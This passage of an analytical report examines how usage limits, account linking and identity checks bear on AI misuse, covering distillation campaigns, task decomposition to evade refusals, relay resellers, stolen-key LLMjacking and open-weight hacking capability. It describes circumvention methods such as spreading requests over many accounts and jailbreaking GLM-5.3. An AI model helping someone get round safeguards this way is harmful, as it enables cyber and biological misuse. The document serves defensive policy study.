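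Anthropic has an interest in this dispute because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Outsiders can't check its counts because they don't have its account records. Blaming the wrong company would matter little for the question of usage limits, but a mistake in sorting the traffic would matter more. One network mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so Anthropic may have counted some ordinary use as distillation or missed some distillation.

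### How much of each limit the accounts used

The June campaign is the easiest to compare with the ceiling of accounts × rate × lifetime, because Anthropic reported its dates and its numbers of accounts and exchanges. If all 25,000 accounts had stayed open for the full 45 days, each would have averaged 26 exchanges a day, compared with the 23 prompts a day that novices sent in Hong and colleagues' biology trial. Together, the accounts averaged 640,000 exchanges a day.

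Most accounts probably didn't last that long. Anthropic hasn't published their lifetimes, so the table gives three possible lifetimes and compares the resulting request rates with the 50 requests a minute that Anthropic allowed on its lowest paid tier in May 2026.

| Average life of an account | Accounts open at once | Exchanges per account per day | Share of the request limit |
|---|---|---|---|
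| 45 days | 25,000 | 26 | 0.04% |
| 7 days | 3,900 | 165 | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 560 | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Even if every account had lasted only a day, the average account would have used less than 2% of its permitted requests. Nine accounts running at the limit all day could have sent as many requests as the whole network.

Token limits could have restricted the campaign more. If each exchange needed 10,000 input tokens, the old lowest limit of 30,000 a minute would have allowed 4,320 exchanges per account per day, and the campaign would have required about 150 accounts. Spending caps would have restricted it further. If each exchange produced 1,000 output tokens, the output alone would cost about $1.15 million at Claude Fable 5.2's current price. That equals about 2,300 of the $500 monthly allowances on today's lowest standard tier, and the network had more than ten times that many accounts.

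So the operators probably did not need 25,000 accounts to get around usage limits. Anthropic's explanation is that large networks have no single point of failure, because when Anthropic bans one account, a new one replaces it. Spreading the work also makes each account look more ordinary.

Some accounts were much busier than the average. The US agencies say Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Limits do constrain a shared subscription, and lowering them would force the team to buy more subscriptions. That would make distillation more expensive, but a company trying to avoid the far larger cost of developing a frontier model could probably afford it.

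A provider would need a very low cap to restrict the average account in the June campaign. A cap of ten exchanges a day would have limited 25,000 accounts to 11.25 million exchanges in 45 days, about 61 per cent less than the reported total. It would also have cut off ordinary customers after their tenth exchange of the day.

Some distillation needs far fewer exchanges. Anthropic says some labs want tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. If 50,000 tasks were spread over 25,000 accounts, each account would handle two. One account sending 50 prompts a minute could send the Gemini campaign's 100,000 prompts in about 33 hours. Google's systems recognised that campaign in real time, and Google says this protected the model's internal reasoning, so detection mattered more than volume in that case.

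### Shortening the life of accounts

A provider can also reduce the total by closing accounts sooner or by making new ones harder to open. In a long campaign with a steady supply of new accounts:

total exchanges = new accounts per day × average life × exchanges per account per day × days

The next table applies this to the June campaign, assuming that accounts lasted a week on average and that the operators couldn't have opened them faster.

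| Change | New accounts per day | Average life (days) | Exchanges per account per day | Total in 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 556 | 7 | 165 | 29 million |
| Half the rate | 556 | 7 | 82 | 14 million |
| Half the life | 556 | 3.5 | 165 | 14 million |
| Half the supply | 278 | 7 | 165 | 14 million |
| Accounts linked in groups of ten | 556 | 0.7 | 165 | 2.9 million |

Halving any of the first three quantities halves the total, but the measures affect different people. To halve the rate, the provider would have to cap accounts at 82 exchanges a day, which an automated customer on the old lowest tier could use up in less than two minutes. Closing fraudulent accounts in half the time would not affect legitimate customers unless the provider closed some of their accounts by mistake.

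Linking accounts has a larger effect because one detection can close many of them. If the provider has the same independent chance of catching each account on any given day, the first detection in a group of ten comes, on average, ten times sooner than the detection of any particular account. If the provider then closes the whole group, the average life of an account falls from seven days to less than one. In practice, the provider would miss some links and get others wrong.

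The calculation holds only if the operators cannot replace accounts faster. If they can, halving the life of each account just means they need 50,000 accounts instead of 25,000. At an invented cost of $5 per account, the extra accounts would add $125,000, little more than a tenth of the $1.15 million for output. Lowering the rate has the same weakness. Identity checks can slow how quickly operators replace accounts, and Anthropic has strengthened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts most often exploited.

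Stopping a distillation campaign quickly matters because the distiller keeps every answer it has collected. A campaign that Anthropic shuts down halfway still leaves the distiller with half the data, whereas an interrupted cyberattack may achieve nothing. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

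### How providers link accounts

Anthropic linked the accounts through their IP addresses, request metadata, and infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms.

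Repeated prompts were another sign. Variations of one harmless-looking request for data analysis could arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. These signs can appear even when no single account is unusually busy. Volume did help Anthropic recognise the campaigns, but only after it added up usage across many accounts.

Moonshot used several types of account, which made its activity harder to recognise as one campaign. Distillers also use several providers. If an operator divides its requests equally among four companies, each sees only a quarter of the activity, and no provider's limit applies to the total. The US agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. The three immediate actions they recommend do not include lower usage limits.

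Another of those recommendations is for providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This would make the data less valuable without alerting the operator, who might otherwise open a new account. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. Customers at least find out when they hit a rate limit or have their account closed.

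### Defences that remember earlier requests

Distillers need a lot of output, but the same problem of scattered activity arises with much smaller numbers of requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied attackers who break a harmful task into parts that look harmless on their own. The attacker has a weak model without safeguards and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The strong model's contribution is:

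uplift = success rate using the strong model − success rate using the weak model alone

To measure this, Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models couldn't answer and safe models would refuse to answer. They started with 4,800 candidates and kept those on which several strong models without strict safeguards agreed, then those that a safety-trained model refused, and finally those that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions. They also produced a set on cybersecurity.

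The table gives the percentage of biology questions each model answered correctly. In the last column, the attacker's weak model had extra training in dividing up tasks.

| Strong model | Asked directly (%) | Task divided up (%) | With extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

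Dividing the task helped most with the models that refused most often. The uplift is smaller than it appears from the first two columns, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while the weak model scores about the same as guessing. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25 per cent, and the uplift from GPT-5 would be about 20 to 26 points.

Each attempt used at most 12 requests to the strong model. An account on Anthropic's old lowest tier could send 12 requests in about 15 seconds, so rate limits are irrelevant to this kind of attack.

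Brown and colleagues instead recommend stateful defences, which record each user's requests and answers and assess them together. Detectors that look at one prompt at a time were much worse at recognising the divided tasks than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues cite people who used AI models to get remote jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter or an interview answer is harmless by itself, and the provider could recognise the fraud only by considering many requests together. Stateful defences showed promise, but the researchers do not claim that the problem is solved.

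This kind of defence depends on knowing which requests come from the same user. Brown and colleagues assume that each user has a stable account or other identifier, but they acknowledge that attackers may change accounts. If an attacker sent 12 related requests from 12 accounts, each account's record would contain one harmless-looking request, and no single record would reveal the pattern. A provider that linked the accounts could combine their records and see it. Linking accounts therefore helps against small, dangerous projects as well as bulk collection.

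### Simulating coordinated accounts

Researchers have little real data for testing such detectors, because a provider that published its confirmed cases would reveal how much misuse had got through and show attackers which behaviour its systems recognise. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) therefore simulates the users of an imaginary AI company, including coordinated groups of accounts.

In the simulation, a session's features affect one another, so a session with more requests uses more tokens. They also depend on the account's earlier sessions and on the state of any campaign the account belongs to. In a simulated distillation campaign, for example, the accounts gradually cover a field of knowledge between them and share a record of their progress. Lee points out that without that shared state, a network of fake accounts would just be a set of unrelated users.

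About 98 per cent of the sessions were benign. The rest involved eight types of misuse, including distillation, jailbreaking and the use of stolen credentials. Lee trained a detector made of many small decision trees to separate malicious sessions from benign ones and identify the type of misuse.

| Test | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign, judged against the truth | AUPRC | 0.993 |
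| Malicious or benign, judged against a safety team's labels | AUPRC | 0.313 |
| Type of misuse, choosing the most likely | Macro-F1 | 0.295 |
| Type of misuse, with adjusted thresholds | Macro-F1 | 0.489 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, combines the share of flagged sessions that are malicious with the share of malicious sessions the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flags sessions at random would score about 0.02 here. Macro-F1 also combines these two shares, but gives rare and common types of session equal weight.

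The detector made the same predictions in the first two tests, so it did equally well in both. Its score fell because a real safety team doesn't know about all the misuse on its platform, and some of its information is late or wrong. If a team had identified only a third of the malicious sessions, even a perfect detector would seem to be wrong about two of every three sessions it flagged, and would score about 0.33. A provider could easily conclude from such a score that a good detector was poor, and fail to close accounts that it should.

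Lee trained and tested the detector on data from the same simulator, so the near-perfect score mainly shows that the simulated attackers behaved consistently. Real attackers change their behaviour when a provider closes their accounts. The data include coordinated campaigns, but the detector assesses each session separately. Lee also leaves out campaigns that combine several types of misuse, because finding them requires information from many accounts, so the study can't show how much linking accounts would help. The simulator could eventually be used to study rate limits directly, since it can in principle generate the same session with and without one, but Lee leaves that for later work.

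### Quotas as a tool for regulators

Governments could also require providers to restrict use. Ansari argues that governments need ways to regulate models after training, because existing thresholds don't account for inference. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, regardless of how much computation people later use to run it.

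Ansari considers three levels of adversary capability and four roles: the developer that trains a model, the deployer that serves it, the end user, and anyone who modifies it or builds software around it. The main conclusions cover all twenty mechanisms in the survey, including quotas.

| Adversary | Ansari's conclusion | What it means for a quota |
|---|---|---|
| User with low or medium capability | Readiness holds if the deployer cooperates | The provider can enforce it |
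| User with high capability | Readiness does not hold | The user may have many accounts |
| State-level deployer with high capability | No mechanism is adequate | The deployer can ignore it |
| Someone who modifies the model | Controls inside the model can fail, but those on the platform can survive | It still applies on the provider's servers |

A company that can run 25,000 accounts is presumably a high-capability user, so the distillation campaigns fall outside the conditions under which Ansari considers these mechanisms ready. Ansari lists spreading requests across many false identities as a threat from users.

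A regulator, unlike a single provider, could set a quota for each customer across all providers. To enforce it, the providers would need to recognise the same customer on every platform. Ansari notes that identity checks for training cover a few large, identifiable customers running long jobs, while checks for inference would have to handle huge numbers of small, automated requests. Inference checks would also raise greater privacy concerns, because a record of someone's requests to a model reveals much more about them than a record of how much computing power they rented.

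## Resold access and stolen keys

A provider that recognised the same customer on every platform would still learn little if that customer were a reseller. A relay resells access by forwarding its customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. The provider's limits apply to those accounts, and the person who wrote a request may never have opened an account with the provider. A stolen key hides its user in much the same way, except that the account belongs to a victim, who pays the bill.

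### What the provider sees

A relay gives each customer their own key, records their use, and forwards each request using one of the relay's provider keys. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined five open-source relay programs. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, so many customers could look like one account to OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of this business is legitimate. OpenRouter, which tells customers where it routes their requests, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month.

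Pooling spreads each customer's requests across many accounts, as a network of fake accounts does, and also mixes them with other customers' requests. If 1,000 customers shared 100 accounts evenly, the 200 harmful answers in the earlier example of a biological attacker would average two per account, among many ordinary ones. Closing one account would barely inconvenience the attacker.

A per-account limit restricts the total usage a relay can sell from each account, and the relay decides how to divide that usage among its customers. If those 1,000 customers each sent 20 requests a day, a single account on Anthropic's lowest paid tier in May 2026 could have handled three times their combined requests. But if each customer used $20 a month at official prices, the relay would need 40 accounts with today's lowest spending cap of $500.

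Safeguards that act on each request still work if the reseller forwards the request to the real model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, sent harmful requests with known jailbreaks to three resellers and to the official APIs. The resold models were not consistently more compliant. For one Gemini model, all three resellers returned less harmful answers than the official API. For GPT-5-mini, one reseller's version scored 0.04 for harmfulness under one attack, compared with 0.02 for the official version. Some of these differences may be due to resellers serving other models.

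### Suppliers, relays and brokers

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a supply chain that serves mainland China. Account suppliers obtain accounts in bulk. Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of them, manage their rate limits, and move traffic off any account that a provider flags. Relays sell access to the pool, with billing and customer support. Their customers are mostly developers and small companies looking for cheap access, though some larger buyers collect outputs for distillation. Many operators run both the pool and the relay.

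Token brokers instead resell unused credits that providers give to start-ups. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) found sellers offering these at 30 to 80 per cent off. One broker claimed it could supply $100,000 of use a day. Lenhard did not test the claim, but if it is true, the broker's monthly supply would equal the combined spending caps of 15 accounts on Anthropic's highest standard tier, or 6,000 on the lowest. Lenhard roughly estimates the whole broker market at tens of millions of credits.

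| Type of access | Reported price | Cost of $1,000 of official use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cheapest relays tracked by Lenhard | 94–98% off | $22–59 |
| Resellers in China, according to An | 90% off | $100 |
| Unused start-up credits | 30–80% off | $200–700 |
| Service that Google believes uses stolen keys | About $60 a month, unlimited | – |

The second row comes from *China's Token Grey Market* (An, 2026), a ZDNet Korea column based on The Information's article *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The article describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026), published by Lawfare, cites the same article and adds that resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward requests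 through accounts registered abroad.

Lenhard's figures need some care because they appear on the blog of Vectoral, a company with a commercial interest in the problem, and the first row covers only the cheapest ten of the 49 relays Lenhard tracks. Lenhard also gives the wrong price for a package of $3,333 in Anthropic credit that sells for 425 yuan. The stated price of $0.13 per dollar of use is what you get by dividing yuan by dollars without converting. Since 425 yuan is about $60, the real price is roughly 2 cents per dollar, in line with the other discounts.

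A bulk deal with a provider could not plausibly explain a discount of 94 per cent or more. Lenhard lists free trial credit and payment fraud among the relays' sources, so providers and victims of card theft are probably paying for much of what the relays sell. The real discount may also be smaller than it appears, because some relays don't deliver the model they advertise.

### What a limit adds to the price

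If a relay pays nothing for the use itself, its main cost is replacing accounts:

cost per dollar of use = cost of obtaining an account ÷ use it supplies before it closes or reaches its cap

The next table applies this to two invented account costs.

| Cost of obtaining an account | Supplies $50 of use | Supplies $500 | Supplies $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| $100 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $0.02 |

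Lowering a spending cap from $500 to $50 (one column to the left in the table) means the relay needs ten times as many accounts, so its cost rises tenfold. If accounts cost $5 each, it could still sell at a large discount. At $100 each, it would have to charge twice the official price and would lose every customer who could buy directly from the provider. A limit therefore hurts relays most when accounts are already expensive.

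Whether a higher price would deter an attacker depends on how much use the attacker needs. The table below compares the cost of four projects from earlier sections at list price, at a relay charging 5 per cent of list price, and at that relay after a tenfold price rise.

| Project | Official price | At 5% of list price | At 50% of list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 answers for a novice | $40 | $2 | $20 |
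| One hacking run of 100 million tokens | $85 | $4.25 | $42.50 |
| Thirty such runs | $2,550 | $128 | $1,275 |
| Output from the June distillation campaign | $1.15 million | $57,500 | $575,000 |

A serious attacker would pay any of these prices. Even after the tenfold increase, the 30 hacking runs would cost less than many laptops, and a state-sponsored group or a successful criminal could easily afford them. The distiller's extra half a million dollars would probably deter only a small company. Price matters more to hobbyists and people who want cheap programming help, who seem to make up most of the market.

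Someone whom a provider has banned, or who doesn't want an account in their own name, may also pay a relay more than the official price. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays and easily found ten that charged about the official price or more. They were looking for that many, so the number doesn't measure how common such relays are, but it does show that some relays offer something other than a discount.

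### Stolen credentials

A stolen key comes with the victim's rate limits, so a large, established company's key is worth far more to a thief than a new account's. Identity checks don't help either, because the victim has already passed them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers several such thefts that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2026. "LLMjacking" is the security industry's name for hijacking someone else's paid access to a model. According to David's summary of the findings, *LLMjacking* (2026), fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Google sells cloud security, but these figures come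 from incidents it handled. In 2024, the security company Sysdig had estimated that an attacker could run up charges of over $100,000 a day.

A thief spending $100,000 a day would reach Anthropic's lowest monthly cap of $500 in about seven minutes and its highest standard cap of $200,000 in two days. The organisations that lost $1 million must have had higher limits, or lost the money over several months or across several services.

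David reports that one attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 1,040 a minute. Under Anthropic's May 2026 limits, sustaining that rate would have taken 21 accounts on the lowest tier, or one account on the top standard tier using about a quarter of its request limit.

In several of Google's cases, the victim had never used the AI service. The attackers stole access to the company's wider cloud account, switched the service on and ran up charges within minutes or hours. A business that has no use for AI is unlikely to have thought about setting a spending limit for it. This kind of theft should at least be easy to notice, since a growing customer's spending does not normally jump from nothing to tens of thousands of dollars in a day. A cloud provider could hold newly activated AI services to a low limit until someone at the customer's company confirmed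 the change, and few legitimate customers would suffer much from the delay.

Thieves use some of the stolen access themselves and sell the rest. Google believes the $60-a-month service in the price table pools stolen keys. Red Canary's *cloud service hijacking* notes that such sellers keep several accounts so that losing one does not interrupt service. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Pillar set up to imitate exposed AI systems. The decoy recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, and Pillar's researchers traced some of them to an operation that sold hijacked access through a commercial marketplace.

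Stolen access makes the price calculation even worse for defenders because the thief pays nothing per token. A cap on one key therefore only raises the number of keys the thief needs. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, warns of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if companies leave these resources unprotected.

### The June 2026 attack tool

Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, reports that Sysdig watched someone use another party's model server to run an automated hacking tool. The tool could examine a target, look for known flaws, write code to exploit them and search for passwords, with the model making the decisions at each stage. Sysdig observed four sessions on 12 and 14 June 2026, totalling about 15 hours. The tool was still being built, as its developer kept adding stages and rewriting instructions during the first session.

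The server ran on its owner's hardware and accepted requests from anyone on the internet without a password, so the developer used no stolen key and had no quota or bill. The targets were all on a private network, and some were practice applications that the developer appears to have built. Clark says the intention is unclear and the tool could have a legitimate purpose, although using someone else's server without permission would still be illegal.

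A provider's rate limit probably would not have slowed this tool much. It made hundreds of model calls per attack, and at 50 requests a minute, 500 calls take ten minutes. The cost may have mattered more. The tool's requests included the names of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests to Clark that the developer had switched from paid services to a free server. If so, metering pushed the developer towards weaker models, which helps if a weaker model makes the attack less likely to succeed. But a developer might use free capacity for repeated testing and pay for a better model for real attacks.

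### Countermeasures

Spending caps are much easier to adopt against key theft than against ordinary misuse, because the key's owner has a strong reason to limit spending. A company that rarely spends more than $500 a day could set a daily cap of $1,000, which would cut the loss from a thief spending $100,000 a day by 99 per cent. An alert without a cap is weaker, because the same thief would spend another $33,000 if nobody read it for eight hours.

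Such a cap protects the company's money better than it protects other people from misuse. At AISI's price of $85 a run, $1,000 buys eleven hacking runs of 100 million tokens, and a thief with ten keys, each capped at $1,000, can buy more than a hundred. In Google's cases, attackers also created new keys and accounts after they gained access. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole organisation, and changing it should require permissions that a stolen key doesn't have.

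Regional blocks have had less success. Anthropic forbids sales in unsupported regions and OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that resell access there, yet IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports rapid growth in resale. Blocks still impose some cost and inconvenience on Chinese users, but they also send ordinary users to the same relays as attackers. Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 research papers, most by researchers in places such as China where access is restricted. Ordinary users' payments fund the relays, and their harmless requests make the harmful ones harder to find.

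Identity verification makes it harder for a relay to obtain accounts. If it raised the cost of an account from $5 to $100, it would raise the relay's costs as much as cutting each account's use to a twentieth. But there is already a market for getting past it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists brokers who create fake credentials and describes people being exploited for their biometric data. Verification also checks only who opened an account, not who is sending requests through it a month later. A start-up that sells its spare credits may have passed every check honestly.

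A provider could require approved resellers to attach a stable, anonymous customer identifier to each request. It could then apply limits and keep histories for individual customers without learning their names. Honest resellers might accept this, but unauthorised ones would invent the identifiers or leave them out. The provider could find the accounts that unauthorised resellers use by buying access from them, sending requests it can recognise, and looking for those requests in its own logs. Each purchase would expose at least one account, and shared payment or network data might expose the reseller's other accounts.

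Legal action is possible in principle, since the providers' terms prohibit reselling keys and stealing them is a crime. Dagher and colleagues argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers. Finding the people responsible is harder. Of the 17 resellers Zhang and colleagues studied, 15 were run by anonymous individuals, and only one had a valid company registration in China. Four had already shut down when the paper was written, so individual relays may disappear before a case makes progress.

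Public cryptocurrency transaction records could also help investigators trace payments. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) describes how cryptocurrency helps the market, though the company sells tracing tools and so has an interest in this approach. Tracing won't work for customers who pay through WeChat or Alipay, because American investigators largely can't get those records. Court cases are more promising against large account suppliers than against the relays themselves, because removing a large supplier would affect many relays at once.

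### Risks to the buyer

A relay can read, alter and store everything that passes through it. A criminal who uses one to avoid leaving records with Anthropic or OpenAI leaves them with the relay's operator, a stranger who may keep them, sell them or give them to the police. Other customers are a smaller risk. Sun and colleagues showed that people who share a provider credential can sometimes find out whether someone else has sent a particular text, because they also share the provider's cache.

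The buyer may not get the model they paid for either. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 resold models, eight from each of three services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84 per cent of the time and the resold versions were right about 37 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues compared answers from relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with answers from the official services. They flagged differences at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. With so few relays, a gap that large could arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The two worst relays answered about 41 per cent of the questions for Opus 5 correctly, while the official model answered nearly all of them correctly. A substituted model could cause such a difference, but so could a changed setting or instruction. The test also detected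 substitution only 4 per cent of the time in simulations where a smaller OpenAI model replaced Astra on a quarter of requests.

Five relays also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official service did for identical requests, and Wu and colleagues confirmed that one of them charged for the extra tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a short request with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents. A relay that offered a 95 per cent discount but billed for 60,000 extra input tokens would charge 2.5 cents for the same request, so the customer would save almost nothing.

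A dishonest relay that substitutes a weaker model could reduce misuse by making attacks fail. A novice may never notice the substitution, but a hacker whose attacks keep failing can change relays for a few dollars. Relays also pose a risk to automated attacks, because an agent runs the commands it receives and a relay could change them on the way. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless programming requests, but four relays returned instructions to use software tools after the researchers had explicitly switched tools off.

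## Open-weight models, which carry no provider limits

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Unlike a relay's customers, these users don't depend on a provider's servers. They need no account, have no usage quota, and decide how long the model reasons. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, and that developers lose this control permanently once they publish the weights.

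Refusals are part of the model, so a downloaded copy still has them, but AISI says that people with the weights can often remove them easily. Many attackers wouldn't need to remove them. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reports similar results in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques that failed against Claude bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

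### Hardware, electricity and skill

The main physical limit is memory. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. At one byte each, they take up 700 gigabytes, about 22 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. A data-centre server with eight 141-gigabyte processors could hold them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and would need two such servers even at half a byte per parameter. These servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, far more than the $30,000 available to the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but anyone can rent one by the hour.

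Smaller models can run on a home computer but are less capable. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a programming model with 32 billion parameters, which can run on a gaming graphics card if compressed. The model solved 10 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench (25 per cent) when allowed ten attempts at each, whereas Muse Spark, Meta's closed model, solved 65 per cent on the first attempt. This gap may be temporary. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

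Setting up a server takes some skill, but users can instead pay a company to run an open-weight model for them. These hosts can set rate limits and close accounts like any other provider. But no host has exclusive control of the model, so a customer it cuts off can go to another host or rent a server.

### The price of a 50-million-token run

The table compares the cost of running a hacking agent for 50 million tokens. The first three prices are half of AISI's figures for 100 million tokens. The other two are rough estimates for a model of GLM-5.3's size, assuming an eight-processor server rents for $24 an hour and the run takes two hours.

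| How the attacker runs the model | Cost of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, official price | $42.50 |
| GLM-5.2, official hosted price | $23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, official hosted price | $0.60 |
| Rented server, one agent | $48 |
| Rented server shared by ten agents | $5 |

Two hours is plausible if the run has the same mix of tokens as the programming tasks in *AgentDecarbonizer*, since the model would need about 75 minutes to write its output. The last row optimistically assumes that ten agents can share the server without slowing each other down. A server drawing 10 kilowatts for two hours uses about $3 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which the rental price normally includes.

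Renting a server for one agent therefore costs about twice as much as buying the same tokens from an AI host. An attacker might still prefer to rent, because an AI host can read its customers' requests and a company that only rents out servers normally doesn't.

A model that costs less per token can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. On these tasks, the open-weight models were cheaper even without a cap on the closed ones.

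### The gap in hacking ability

Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI compared the release dates of models with similar results. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies this method to hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises Lyptus Research's study of the length of tasks that models can complete. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score.

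| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Length of hacking task | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
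| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The best current estimate is that open-weight models trail the leading closed models in hacking by six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index, just below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

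Raschka's figure of a three-month lag is probably too short for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model overall, but Moonshot says it reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

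A few months' lag can still mean a large difference in results. The table compares two open-weight models with the best American closed models in UK AISI and CAISI's tests from July and August 2026. The closed models' ExploitBench average comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
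| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks with the most severe outcome | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones", full completions | – | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

GLM-5.3 came out a month after Kimi K3 and is better at hacking. Fasano and colleagues compare it to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks on its own. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench among the models Z.ai tested. It did less well in Irregular's tests, completing 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, but that was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

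Some of GLM-5.3's successes may depend on memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and found that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so this may not change the gap between open and closed models much, but it makes both look better at finding unfamiliar flaws than they are.

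### The gap in biology

Evaluators have published much less on biology than on hacking, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but this doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct.

On Meta's virology test, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored about 24 points below the closed Muse Spark. This comparison is rough, and the current gap is probably smaller because Llama 4 is much older than today's open-weight models. The best available guide may be Epoch AI's average lag of four months between closed and open-weight models in general ability, though nobody has shown that it holds for biology.

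Closed frontier models may also be improving more slowly in biology than in hacking. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct increase in capability. If that continues, open-weight models will have time to catch up, and limits on closed models will lose their value against biological misuse sooner.

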